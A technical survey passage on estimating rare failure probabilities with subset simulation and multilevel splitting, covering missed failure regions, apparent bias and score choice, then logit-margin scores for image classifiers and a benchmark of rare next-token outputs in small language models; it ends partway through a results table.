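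Another example, with failure at |u₁u₂| ≥ 15, has four equally likely failure regions, one in each quadrant. In 50 runs, Breitung found all four regions nine times, three regions 29 times, two regions 11 times and one region once. He expected the missed regions to make the estimates too low. Kanjilal and Bect tested this with the threshold at 12, where the failure probability is 1.33 × 10⁻⁶. Over 10,000 runs with 500 particles, the average estimate was slightly too high, at 1.52 × 10⁻⁶. With 4,000 particles, it was 1.38 × 10⁻⁶.

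The omissions did not harm the estimate here because the problem is symmetric. Particles in every quadrant have the same chance of reaching the next level, so the surviving fraction does not depend on which quadrants hold them. A run that loses a region still estimates the total failure probability correctly, but it gives an incomplete list of the ways the system can fail.

### The black swan and the replies to Breitung

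Defenders of subset simulation knew that it could miss failures. S. K. Au, who introduced the method with J. L. Beck in 2001, included an example called the black swan in a 2014 textbook he wrote with Y. Wang. According to Breitung, this example differs in difficulty from his own functions because the particles move in the right direction but may not spread widely enough to reach the failure region.

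As a remedy, Au and Wang propose plotting the estimated probability of exceeding each level against the level and looking for sharp bends, or doglegs, in the curve. A bend is a sign that the system behaves differently beyond a certain level. Breitung objects that his other examples depend on the geometry of the failure regions, which this curve generally does not reveal. The one-dimensional example supports his objection, because the curves from the 87% of runs that miss the left-hand region follow the tail of a normal distribution, which has no sharp bend.

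Au also co-wrote *Robustness of Subset Simulation to Functional Forms of Limit State Functions* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which studies the problem of equivalent formulas. The paper describes subset simulation as robust and efficient, but notes that engineers can write the components of a system in different forms, and offers an improved version of the method. The documentation of OpenTURNS, a software library for uncertainty analysis, comes closer to Breitung's view. Its *Subset sampling method* warns that the method may not converge to the true probability on the counterexamples from Au and Wang and from Breitung.

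Breitung concedes that subset simulation would solve all his examples with enough particles and runs, but he objects that its output doesn't show when more are needed. He recommends it only where another method can verify the result. He prefers to search directly for the most likely failure points, starting from several places, and to approximate the probability around each one.

### Apparent bias

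The same problem occurs in path problems when several routes lead to failure. *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (1999), by Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, tests splitting on a two-queue network whose first server is the bottleneck, with the length of the second queue as the score. For an overflow at 20 customers, the estimate was 3.85 × 10⁻⁶ and the true value was 3.82 × 10⁻⁶. At 100 customers, the estimate was 7.9 × 10⁻³², 40 times lower than the true value of 3.16 × 10⁻³⁰. The reported margin of error of 188% was a clear warning, but the true value was still 14 times the top of that range.

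Splitting is correct on average for this network, but nearly all runs give estimates that are too low, and very rare runs give estimates high enough to compensate. Researchers call this shortfall apparent bias.

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) measures the effect with millions of runs of 100 trajectories each. The test problem is a particle moving at random in a landscape with two deep wells connected by two channels. The particle starts near the left-hand well, and the rare event is that it reaches the right-hand well before falling back. At the lowest of three temperatures, the probability of this event is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹.

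One of the scores is the particle's horizontal position. With this score, all the successful trajectories used the lower channel in 99% of the successful runs, and these runs gave an average estimate of 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹. In one successful run out of 2,500, all the successful trajectories used the upper channel. Those runs gave an average estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, almost 8,000 times larger, and supplied about three quarters of the overall average. In a similar calculation with six million runs, leaving out the 100 largest estimates lowered the average from 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

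Another score, the distance from the bottom of the starting well, divided the successful runs about equally between the channels. The estimates averaged 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for runs through the upper channel and 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ for runs through the lower channel, so the overall average settled much sooner. In a second landscape with only one route between the wells, the difference between scores disappeared. When a change to that landscape's shape opened a second route, the estimates from the horizontal position again fluctuated much more than those from the other scores.

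Even with the best score, the hitting probability, the estimate is approximately log-normally distributed, so its median lies below its mean. With 100 trajectories and a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰, the median estimate is about 11% too low. With a poor score, it can be too low by a factor of 40 or more.

### More particles

A larger population makes it more likely that some particles start near every failure region. In the one-dimensional example, 10,000 particles still miss the left-hand region in 26% of runs, and a relative error of 10% takes about 600,000 particles. Each run passes through five populations, so it needs three million score evaluations even with only one sampler step per particle. Plain sampling reaches the same accuracy with 2.9 million, so splitting with this score no longer has an advantage.

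Kanjilal and Bect's results for the piecewise linear function show the same thing. Each error factor in the table below is the root-mean-square error on a logarithmic scale, converted to a multiple, so a factor of 10 means that a typical estimate is ten times too high or too low. The last column is for their own method.

| Particles per level | Average estimate, subset simulation | Error factor, subset simulation | Error factor, directional subset simulation |
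|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.46 × 10⁻⁵ | 138 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 78 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.21 × 10⁻⁵ | 36 | 2.1 |
| 4,000 | 3.26 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 | 1.5 |

With 1,000 particles, subset simulation used an average of 8,428 score evaluations and had a relative error of 192%, while plain sampling with the same number of evaluations would have an error of 193%. With 4,000 particles, the errors are 92% and 103%, respectively.

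### Separate runs and separate levels

If the failure regions are known, each can have a separate splitting run with its own score. In the one-dimensional example, a run with the score x estimates the probability of the right-hand region, and a run with the score −x estimates that of the left-hand region. Neither score has a flat stretch. With 1,000 particles in each run and a perfect sampler, the sum of the two estimates has a relative error of about 18%.

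*A Separated Splitting Technique for Disconnected Rare Event Sets* (Wadman, Crommelin and Frank, 2014) develops this idea for path problems. A path can enter both regions, so adding the two probabilities would count some paths twice. The run for the second region therefore discards any path that enters the first region. It also follows each path that reaches the second region until the time limit, to check that the path does not enter the first region later.

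One test process moves on a line, drifting towards −2 when it is negative and towards 2 when it is positive. It starts at −2 and fails if it reaches −6 or 4 within ten units of time. The single-run score was the proximity to whichever region was relatively closer. On the first level, 67 of the 100 successful paths were on the left. On the second level only eight were, and after that none. The pull back towards −2 strengthens as a path moves left, while a path that gets past zero drifts to 2 by itself. Almost all of the failure probability, 3.5 × 10⁻³, belongs to the right-hand region, so the early copies on the left were wasted.

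Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues had already shown in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (1998) that the levels need to be consistent with the most likely path to the rare event. In this test, the most likely path to the first level goes left, but the most likely path to failure goes right.

The penalty grew as Wadman and colleagues made the event rarer. In their hardest version, where the two regions have similar probabilities, the single run had a relative error of about 120%, and its squared relative error was 15 times the theoretical limit for a good score. The two separate runs had a combined relative error of about 22%, so using two runs instead of one reduced the variance about 30-fold.

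The method needs a list of the failure regions, which nobody has in many problems. Kanjilal and Bect instead divide the input space into cones of directions from the origin and give each cone its own levels, so particles compete only with others in the same cone. All the cones advance together in one run, which can stop once the cones that have not reached failure could add only 0.1% to the total.

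On the piecewise linear function, a division that separated the two failure regions gave the much smaller errors in the table. But a division into left and right halves put the main region in the same cone as half of the smaller one, and the error factor with 500 particles was 76, almost the same as without division. On the problem with four equal regions, the method placed particles in all four, but it was slightly less accurate than ordinary subset simulation because it estimated more levels with the same number of particles. The obvious default is to divide by the signs of the inputs, but this creates 2ⁿ cones for n inputs, or about a million for 20. Kanjilal and Bect suggest that future versions could find the cones by clustering the particles during the run.

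Other methods change how the population moves. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, propose a branching version of subset simulation for cases where the score or the shape of the input space traps the particles. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, replace the Markov chains with several sampling distributions that adapt as the levels rise. They argue that one group of samples can dominate the choice of levels in ordinary subset simulation, so their method selects the best samples from each distribution before setting the next level.

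On a test function with three failure regions, Helal and Elvira's method had a relative error of 3% with six distributions and 200 samples from each per iteration. An earlier method, which combines subset simulation and importance sampling and uses a single distribution, had an error of 73% with 200 samples per iteration. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it drew six times as many samples per iteration. The failure probability was 3.5 × 10⁻³, high enough for plain sampling to reach a 10% error with about 29,000 samples.

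### A second score as a check

Every valid score gives the same estimate on average, so if two scores give clearly different results, at least one has not converged. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* recommends running several scores and adding runs until their confidence intervals overlap. At a temperature lower than those described above, three intervals did not overlap even after six million runs per score. Blandfort's dissertation on structural reliability similarly proposes checking subset simulation by changing the geometry of the limit state.

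In the one-dimensional example, a suitable second score is the larger of x − 4.5 and −x − 4, which measures how close an input is to the nearer failure region. Its first level keeps inputs above about 1.95 or below about −1.45, so roughly a quarter of the survivors are on the right and the rest are on the left. Both groups continue to failure, and the run gives an estimate of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. The original score gives 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ in most runs, so the tenfold difference between the two estimates is easy to notice.

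The check works only if the second score ranks inputs differently at the early levels, where particles vanish from a region, so an increasing function of the original score doesn't help. If both scores miss the same failure region, they will give the same wrong estimate. Choosing a score based on distance doesn't guarantee that the check will work either. In Wadman and colleagues' test, the proximity score sent most of the early copies in the wrong direction.

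## Image classifiers: the logit margin

The gap between an image classifier's logits can serve as the score, because it measures how close an input is to a different prediction. Webb and colleagues used this gap in 2018 to estimate failure probabilities, and *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists their estimator as the first to treat the network as a black box.

Webb and colleagues estimate the probability that a random image within a small distance of a given image gets a different prediction. Researchers who verify neural networks usually ask instead whether any such image exists. Proving that none does becomes infeasible for large networks, and finding one doesn't show how common such images are.

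The random input is a test image with noise. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the noise shifts each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, with all shifts equally likely. Let c be the class that the network predicts for the original image, and let z_i(x) be the logit of class i for the noisy image x. The score is the margin

s(x) = max over i ≠ c of [z_i(x) − z_c(x)].

The margin is negative when every other logit is smaller than that of c. It reaches zero when the largest of them equals the logit of c, and Webb and colleagues count this tie as a failure. With any number of classes, an input is therefore misclassified exactly when its margin is at least zero. Each evaluation takes one forward pass.

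The "correct" class here is the network's prediction for the clean image. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) defines robustness with the true label instead. The two definitions agree for images that the network classifies correctly. If the network misclassifies the clean image, the margin against the true label is already positive before any noise is added, so failure is not a rare event.

### Margin, probability and loss

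An alternative to the margin is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. The softmax function gives this probability as p_c = e^(z_c) / Σ e^(z_j), where the sum runs over the logits of all classes. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −log p_c, which rises whenever the error probability 1 − p_c rises, so the two are equivalent as scores for splitting. The margin is not equivalent to them, as four sets of logits for a three-class problem show, with the correct class listed first in each.

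| Logits | Margin | Error probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −5) | −1.0 | 0.27 | correct |
| (2, 0.9, 0.9) | −1.1 | 0.40 | correct |
| (1, 0.9, 0.9) | −0.1 | 0.64 | correct |
| (1, 1.1, −5) | 0.1 | 0.53 | wrong |

The margin ranks the input in the top row as closer to failure than the one below it, but the top input has the lower error probability. This can happen because the margin depends only on the strongest rival class, while the error probability is a sum over all the rival classes. The log-odds of an error are log Σ e^(z_i − z_c), with the sum over the rival classes. The largest term is e^s, and there are C − 1 terms for C classes, so the log-odds lie between s and s + log(C − 1). They equal the margin with two classes, and can exceed it by up to 2.2 with ten classes and 6.9 with a thousand.

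The bottom two rows show a more serious problem. The classifier is right when the correct class's probability is 0.36 and wrong when that probability is 0.47, so no single threshold on it separates successes from failures. The correct class always wins if its probability is above 1/2 and always loses if it is below 1/C. In between, the result depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. A splitting run that uses the loss and stops at p_c = 1/2 estimates the probability of a larger event that includes every failure and many correct but unconfident predictions. Multiplying the estimate by the fraction of final particles that the classifier gets wrong corrects this, but a run that uses the margin doesn't need this step.

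*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) allows the margin to be computed from either logits or probabilities. Both versions cross zero at the same inputs, but they can order other inputs differently. In the table, the probability margin is −0.46 for the top row and −0.40 for the second, the reverse of their order by logit margin. Subtracting the logarithms of the probabilities gives the logit margin exactly.

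A classifier's confidence is also a weak guide to how noise will affect its predictions. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, trained a small network to distinguish images whose predictions stay the same under noise from those whose predictions change. It reached 92% accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs in ten classes). The same network, trained to distinguish images with high softmax confidence from those with low confidence, reached 58%. Visible features, such as strong contrast between an object and its background, were related to robustness but mostly not to confidence. This experiment compares different images, whereas splitting compares noisy versions of a single image, so it is only indirect evidence about scores.

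### When probabilities round to 1

Classifiers usually store numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. If only one other class has a non-negligible probability, and the correct class's logit is larger by a gap of g, softmax computes p_c as 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Once g exceeds 24 × ln 2 = 16.6, e^(−g) is below 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and the computer rounds 1 + e^(−g) to 1. Every input with a larger gap therefore has a stored probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly 0. The limit is about 7.6 in 16-bit arithmetic and 37 in 64-bit arithmetic.

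If the correct class's logit leads by about 25 and the noise changes this gap by one or two, all 10,000 particles tie on the loss. The algorithm then discards none of them and multiplies the estimate by 1. The sampler moves the particles at random through the whole input distribution, and the next iteration does the same. Webb and colleagues' stopping rule does not end such a run, because it requires the running estimate to fall and the estimate stays at 1.

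The margin avoids this problem. 32-bit floating-point numbers near −25 are about two millionths apart, so margins of −25.0 and −24.9 stay distinct. The error probability computed from softmax also stays accurate, up to a gap of about 87, if the program adds the rivals' probabilities instead of subtracting p_c from 1.

Rounding can also make the gradient of the loss zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with a standard attack, which changes an image step by step along the gradient of the loss until the prediction changes. The attack was ineffective because almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made the attack much more effective. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary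 Attack* (2019) describes the same problem and avoids it by using gradients of the differences between logits.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, compared attacks that follow the loss with attacks that follow the margin on many classifiers. In the most extreme case, a CIFAR-10 classifier appeared to keep 79.12% accuracy under an attack that followed the loss. The same attack with the margin reduced accuracy to 40.07%, close to the 39.77% reached by a much longer combination of attacks. Most differences were far smaller. On most of the other CIFAR-10 models, the margin lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points more than the loss did. On five classifiers of handwritten digits, it was slightly less effective than the loss, by 0.09 to 0.24 points.

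An attack searches for one failure, so these results measure how easily gradient ascent can increase a score and provide little information about the variance of a splitting estimate. They matter for splitting when the sampler follows the gradient of the score. This approach has become more attractive since *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) showed that gradients can make such estimates much more efficient.

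Croce and Hein also object to the margin, because its size depends on the scale of the logits and an extreme scale could cause rounding errors in its gradient. They divide the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Across 43 models, their best attack left an average accuracy of 54.00% with the loss, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with this ratio. The margin was up to 21 points worse than the ratio on a single model, and never more than 5 points better. Ordinary splitting doesn't depend on the overall scale, but the ratio has a different denominator for each input, so it is a different score. It gives the top row of the table −0.14 and the second row −1, although their margins are almost equal.

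### When the closest rival is not the most likely one

The margin is the largest of several components, one for each rival class. It therefore has the same weakness as Breitung's test functions. The particles can move toward a rival class whose logit rises early but slowly, even when another rival accounts for most of the failures.

Han and colleagues give a formula that separates the two. Suppose that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every pixel and that the logits change linearly with the input. Let g_i be the amount by which the correct logit exceeds that of rival i, and let ‖∇g_i‖ be the length of its gradient. The probability that rival i overtakes the correct class is then

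Φ(−g_i / (σ‖∇g_i‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. What counts is the gap divided by the amount that noise typically moves it.

Suppose the gap to rival A is 2 and the gap to rival B is 10, and noise changes them by normally distributed amounts with standard deviations of 0.4 and 2.5. Closing the gap to A takes a change of five standard deviations, which has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Closing the gap to B takes four, which has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The margin of the clean image is −2 because A is the closest rival, but B accounts for 99% of the failures.

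A level at a margin of about −1.49 keeps the top 10% of noisy images. In almost all the survivors, A has gained more than 1.28 standard deviations. B reaches the same level only after gaining 3.4 standard deviations, which has a probability of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. With 10,000 particles, about three start on B's side. With 300 particles, the number Webb and colleagues used for their largest network, about 90% of runs start with none there.

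If the two rivals gain in independent directions, a particle can drift towards B without losing its lead towards A, and those runs will find the main failure region given enough sampler steps. If they gain in opposite directions, the sampler would have to pass through images below the level, so the run ends near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 110 times too low. Real networks are probably closer to the favourable case, since noise that lowers the correct logit helps every rival at once. Han and colleagues found that the boundaries between classes are far from perpendicular to each other, though this alone doesn't exclude opposing rivals.

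Gowal, Uesato and colleagues measured a similar effect for attacks in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019). Their simplest example has one input dimension and three classes. To the right of the clean input, the logit of one wrong class approaches that of the true class but never exceeds it within the allowed range. To the left, the logit of the other wrong class does exceed it. The margin rises in both directions, so a gradient search from a random starting point fails half the time, and two searches both fail a quarter of the time. Running a separate search for each wrong class always succeeds.

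They then generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When a failure existed, two searches on the margin found one in 96.16% of cases, with a rate of 100% when both rivals could win and 92.39% when only one could. With more classes, the search on the margin also became less effective when fewer rivals could win. A good classifier has few rivals that can win, so the problem is worst for the networks with the rarest failures. The evidence is less clear for deep networks. Targeting each rival separately lowered the accuracy of a well-known handwritten digit classifier to 88.36%, but a carefully tuned search with ordinary gradient steps lowered it slightly further, to 88.21%.

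Splitting can also handle each rival t in a separate run, which uses z_t − z_c as its score and stops when z_t exceeds z_c. Multiplying the run's estimate by the fraction of final particles in which t has the largest logit gives an estimate of the probability that the network predicts t. These events don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to the total failure probability. This takes one run per rival, or 9 for CIFAR-10 and 999 for a classifier with a thousand classes. Gowal and colleagues save time by pursuing only the rivals with the largest logits. This is risky for a probability estimate because it would leave out rival B from the example above.

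Another option is to divide each gap by the length of its gradient before taking the maximum. The score then approximates the distance to the nearest boundary and is still zero in the same place. In the example, about nine in ten of the first survivors would be on B's side. But this requires a backward pass for every rival, and the distances are accurate only where the network is nearly linear. Han and colleagues found that their linear approximations worked best for small amounts of noise and stayed accurate over larger amounts for more robustly trained networks.

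### What a flat or jagged margin does to the sampler

Far from the decision boundary, the margin may hardly vary, or it may jump between neighbouring images. Where it hardly varies, particles have nearly equal scores, and which ones survive depends on small differences unrelated to failure. Where it jumps, most proposed steps fall below the level and the sampler rejects them.

Webb and colleagues' sampler adjusts the radius of each particle's random steps separately. If it accepts fewer than about 23% of a particle's steps, it halves that particle's radius, and otherwise it increases the radius by 2%. On a jagged margin the radius shrinks, so the particle moves less in the same number of steps and stays more similar to its copies. The number of steps needed for a stable estimate is therefore a rough, indirect measure of how difficult the margin is to explore.

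### Webb and colleagues' experiments

Webb and colleagues tested the method on four problems of increasing size.

| Problem | Network | Particles | Most sampler steps per level | Samples for plain sampling | Time per estimate, splitting | Time per estimate, plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | 6 inputs, 2 outputs | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 3 seconds | 3 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2 hidden layers of 256 units | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 × 10⁹ | a few minutes | 20 minutes |
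| CIFAR-10 | 2 hidden layers of 256 units | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 × 10⁹ | a few minutes | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) | DenseNet with 2 million parameters | 300 | 2,000 | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 to 15 minutes | 1 hour |

The collision-detection problem comes from research on formal verification, so the right answers were known. Splitting found violations of all 172 properties that have any. Both splitting and plain sampling correctly reported zero for the other 328. Changing the number of particles between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference. The number of sampler steps mattered little when splitting kept 10% of the particles, but a great deal when it kept 25% or 50%. The network has only two outputs, so the margin and the loss rank its inputs identically, and the experiment can't show which is better.

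Webb and colleagues took ten test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and reduced the noise ε step by step. The estimated failure probability fell along a smooth curve and matched plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for a comparison. On MNIST, 250 sampler steps per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values as MNIST images and needed more steps. On both datasets, the number of steps mattered more for rarer failures.

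The CIFAR-100 network was too large to run on more than 300 particles at once, so each level had only about 30 survivors. Even with a perfect sampler, the relative error at a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ would be about 42%. An error of that size is hard to see on the graph where Webb and colleagues report a close match with plain sampling, because the graph spans many powers of ten.

These comparisons cover only the less rare failures, because five million plain samples give a relative error of 10% or less only for probabilities above 2 × 10⁻⁵, and five billion only above 2 × 10⁻⁸. Below those values, the evidence for the estimates is that they settled as the number of sampler steps grew and that 30 repeated runs agreed. Runs would also agree if they all missed the same failure region, so the rarest estimates are less certain than their small error bars suggest.

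Webb and colleagues also tracked the robustness of one MNIST classifier during training. They trained it normally for 100 passes through the data, then for another 100 with a method that makes it robust to perturbations of up to ε = 0.1 per pixel. They estimated failure probabilities for 50 test images and treated anything below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, as zero. At ε = 0.1, most images were already robust before the robust training began. At ε = 0.2, the robust training helped. At ε = 0.3, robustness began to decline after about 20 passes, so training against small perturbations had made the network more vulnerable to large ones.

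The robust training method can also prove that some images have no failures nearby, but the proofs needed too much memory at ε = 0.2 and 0.3, even for this small network. Splitting did not have this problem, but its results are weaker, because the share of images with an estimate of zero is an upper limit on the share that is robust, while the share with a proof is a lower limit.

Webb and colleagues warn that their measure suits accidental failures better than deliberate attacks. An attacker needs only one image that causes a failure, even if it lies in a region so small that random noise would almost never reach it.

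### Later methods

Tit and colleagues reduce the computation by replacing only the worst particle at each iteration and keeping as few as two particles. They test whether the failure probability lies below a chosen limit, rather than estimating it. For a limit of 10⁻³⁰, they certify the network if the run completes 167 iterations without reaching failure. With a perfect sampler, a network whose failure probability is exactly at the limit would pass 1% of the time. At 50 sampler steps per iteration, the test needs at most about 8,400 network evaluations, compared with about 30 million for splitting with 1,000 particles and 1,000 steps.

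Two particles are too few for an estimate. At a true probability of 10⁻³⁰, their estimator would typically return about 10⁻⁴². They may also be too few to cover several failure regions. Tit and colleagues applied the test to 225 cases from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with a limit of 10⁻⁵⁰. It certified every case that a formal verifier had proved safe, but also nine that the verifier had rejected. Tit and colleagues attribute these errors to the limit being too high. They report the same decisions in ten repeated runs, but the runs would also agree if they all lost the same failure region.

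The test was run on 100 ImageNet photographs that the classifier ResNet50 labels correctly, with a limit of 10⁻¹⁵. It certified 81% of them at ε = 0.02 and 59% at ε = 0.06, using fewer than 1,600 network evaluations per image on average.

*Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) criticizes Webb and colleagues for giving an estimate without a formal bound, and derives a bound from plain random samples. Its formula requires about 11 million samples to show with 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁶, and the number grows in inverse proportion to the target. The guarantee doesn't depend on a sampler, but at 10⁻⁹ it requires 11 billion evaluations.

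In 2025, Zhao listed 15 papers on estimating such probabilities, nearly all about image classifiers. One of them applied Webb and colleagues' procedure to explanations of a classifier's decisions, counting a wrong explanation as a failure. Zhao noted that no benchmark existed for comparing the estimators. Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark later that year, but it compares methods of training networks, using 229 models and seven datasets. They found that training on worst-case perturbations usually also lowers the failure probability under random noise, often by more than methods designed for that purpose, though those methods keep higher accuracy on clean images. They describe the splitting estimator as especially useful for the most robust networks, whose failures are too rare for plain sampling.

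Two other recent papers question the choice of noise distribution and the choice of quantity to estimate, both of which come before the score. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when the noise distribution is unknown. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) replaces the failure probability with the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, and plots it as the noise increases. After rescaling, the squared distance is at most 1, so a failure with a probability of one in a million adds at most a millionth to the average. The average therefore describes typical behaviour and is almost unaffected by rare failures.

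*SCARCE* (2026) replaces hand-designed score functions such as the margin with ones learned from data, because many language model failures have no natural numerical score.

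## A language model's next token: the margin computed from activations

One kind of language model failure, outputting a particular unwanted token, has a natural numerical score. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, as an image classifier does for every class. If it always outputs the token with the largest logit, the logits show how close an input came to causing the failure.

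Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark on this event. It uses three small language models, with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and eight distributions of random input text. Each distribution draws the tokens of a text independently. For example, one produces strings of hexadecimal characters and another random English words.

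To obtain reference probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran the models on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens at random from those that the model outputs with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For hexadecimal text, the two larger models have only 159 and 135 such tokens. Wu and Hilton allowed each estimation method about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would usually return an estimate of zero.

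### Sampling activations in place of text

Splitting needs a conditional sampler that can make small changes to a particle. The smallest change to a text is to replace one token, and this can shift every logit by a large amount.

Searching for texts can also be hopeless in principle. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) account of the benchmark, gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. ARC notes that splitting could be adapted to the benchmark but would still have to search for inputs that trigger the event.

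Parulekar and Liu avoid this search by working with the final-layer activation, a vector of 512 numbers from which the last steps of the model compute the logits. They fit a probability distribution to the activations that random texts produce, then run splitting on that distribution. Each particle is an activation vector, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and scoring it requires only the last steps of the model.

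The drawback is that the particles correspond to no real text. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) points out that the activations a model can reach from text form a countable set. Its theorems concern activations altered by adding a vector, but a sample from a continuous distribution also falls outside this set with probability 1. A run on activations therefore can't return a text that triggers the failure, whereas a run on images returns failing images. The estimate can still be accurate if the fitted distribution gives the failure region about the same probability as the real activations do.

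### The shape of the margin

Let a be the activation and W the output matrix, so that the logits are z(a) = LayerNorm(a)W. For a target token t, the score is

s(a) = z_t(a) − max over j ≠ t of z_j(a).

The margin is positive exactly when the target token has the largest logit. As with image classifiers, this makes it a better score than the target's probability.

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's 512 entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant and adds another (Riechers, 2024, *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*). After the division, every vector has nearly the same length, √512 or about 22.6. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes the same operation as a projection onto a sphere.

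The margin therefore depends almost entirely on the direction of the activation after the average is subtracted, so doubling the vector barely changes the margin. Length has a slight effect only because the formula includes a small constant, typically 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero.

On the normalised vector n, each rival sets one linear condition. If w_j is the column of W for token j, then

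s = min over j ≠ t of n · (w_t − w_j).

The target token is the model's top choice only if its logit exceeds those of all 48,261 other tokens, so the failure region is an intersection of half-spaces, a single convex piece. In an image classifier, by contrast, any class that scores above the correct one causes a failure, so different classes can create separate failure regions. The convex piece's overlap with the sphere can still split in two, for instance if the piece is long and thin and crosses the sphere on opposite sides, but the structure of the problem gives no reason to expect many separate regions.

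The intersection can also be empty, in which case the model never outputs the token. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for such tokens in 150 models and found them in 13, all translation models. The benchmark's targets all occurred in the reference samples, so none of them has an empty intersection.

The score is continuous, but its gradient jumps wherever the leading rival changes. An algorithm that followed this gradient could zigzag between rivals. A sampler that takes random steps has a different problem, because level sets have corners where the gradient jumps. If the boundaries for five rivals meet at right angles, a small random step from the corner stays inside the level set only one time in 32.

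### The fitted distribution and the sampler

A few of the 512 entries in the raw activations vary far more than the rest, so Parulekar and Liu whiten the activations, that is, shift and linearly transform them so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. They estimate the transformation from 65,536 real activations. They then model the 512 whitened coordinates, u, as independent draws from a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with much heavier tails than the normal distribution.

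The sampler is the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. From u, it proposes

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where π is the fitted density, h the step size and ξ a vector of standard normal noise. For this density, the gradient in each coordinate is −6u/(5 + u²), a pull towards the centre that weakens far out in the tails. The algorithm rejects u′ if its score is below the current level. Otherwise it accepts u′ with the probability that keeps the particles distributed according to π within the level set. The score only accepts or rejects moves, so the jumps in its gradient do not affect the proposals.

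Each run uses 2,000 particles, keeps the top 40% at each level and takes 900 sampler steps per level. A target with probability 10⁻⁵ needs about 13 levels, and one with probability 10⁻⁹ needs about 23. With a perfect sampler, the relative error would be about 10% at 10⁻⁵ and 13% at 10⁻⁹.

### Results and the choice of loss

Parulekar and Liu compared splitting with three of Wu and Hilton's methods:

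- Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) divides each whitened activation into a part along one direction, chosen for the target token, and a remainder. It treats the two as independent and combines every part with every remainder, which turns n real activations into n² artificial ones.
- Independent-token importance sampling makes tokens that raise the target's logit more common in the input, and then corrects the estimate for the change.
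- Random-walk importance sampling explores whole texts, favouring those where the target's logit is high, and corrects in the same way.

The ranking of the methods depends on how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. The loss is 5.9 for an estimate 1,000 times too high, 992 for one 1,000 times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. To avoid infinite losses, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted using the true probabilities. After this adjustment, both forms of importance sampling had a lower loss than QLD.

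Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. Their loss stays finite at zero and has an adjustable asymmetry. In its symmetric setting, an estimate 1,000 times too high or too low has a loss of about 59. The asymmetric setting is close to the Itakura–Saito loss. They also corrected a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results.

The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions, where lower is better.

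| Loss | Layers | Splitting | QLD | Importance sampling, independent tokens | Importance sampling, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1 | 17 | 67 | 225 | 456 |
| Symmetric | 2 | 51 | 54 | 443 | 453 |
| Symmetric | 4 | 28 | 47 | 707 | 380 |
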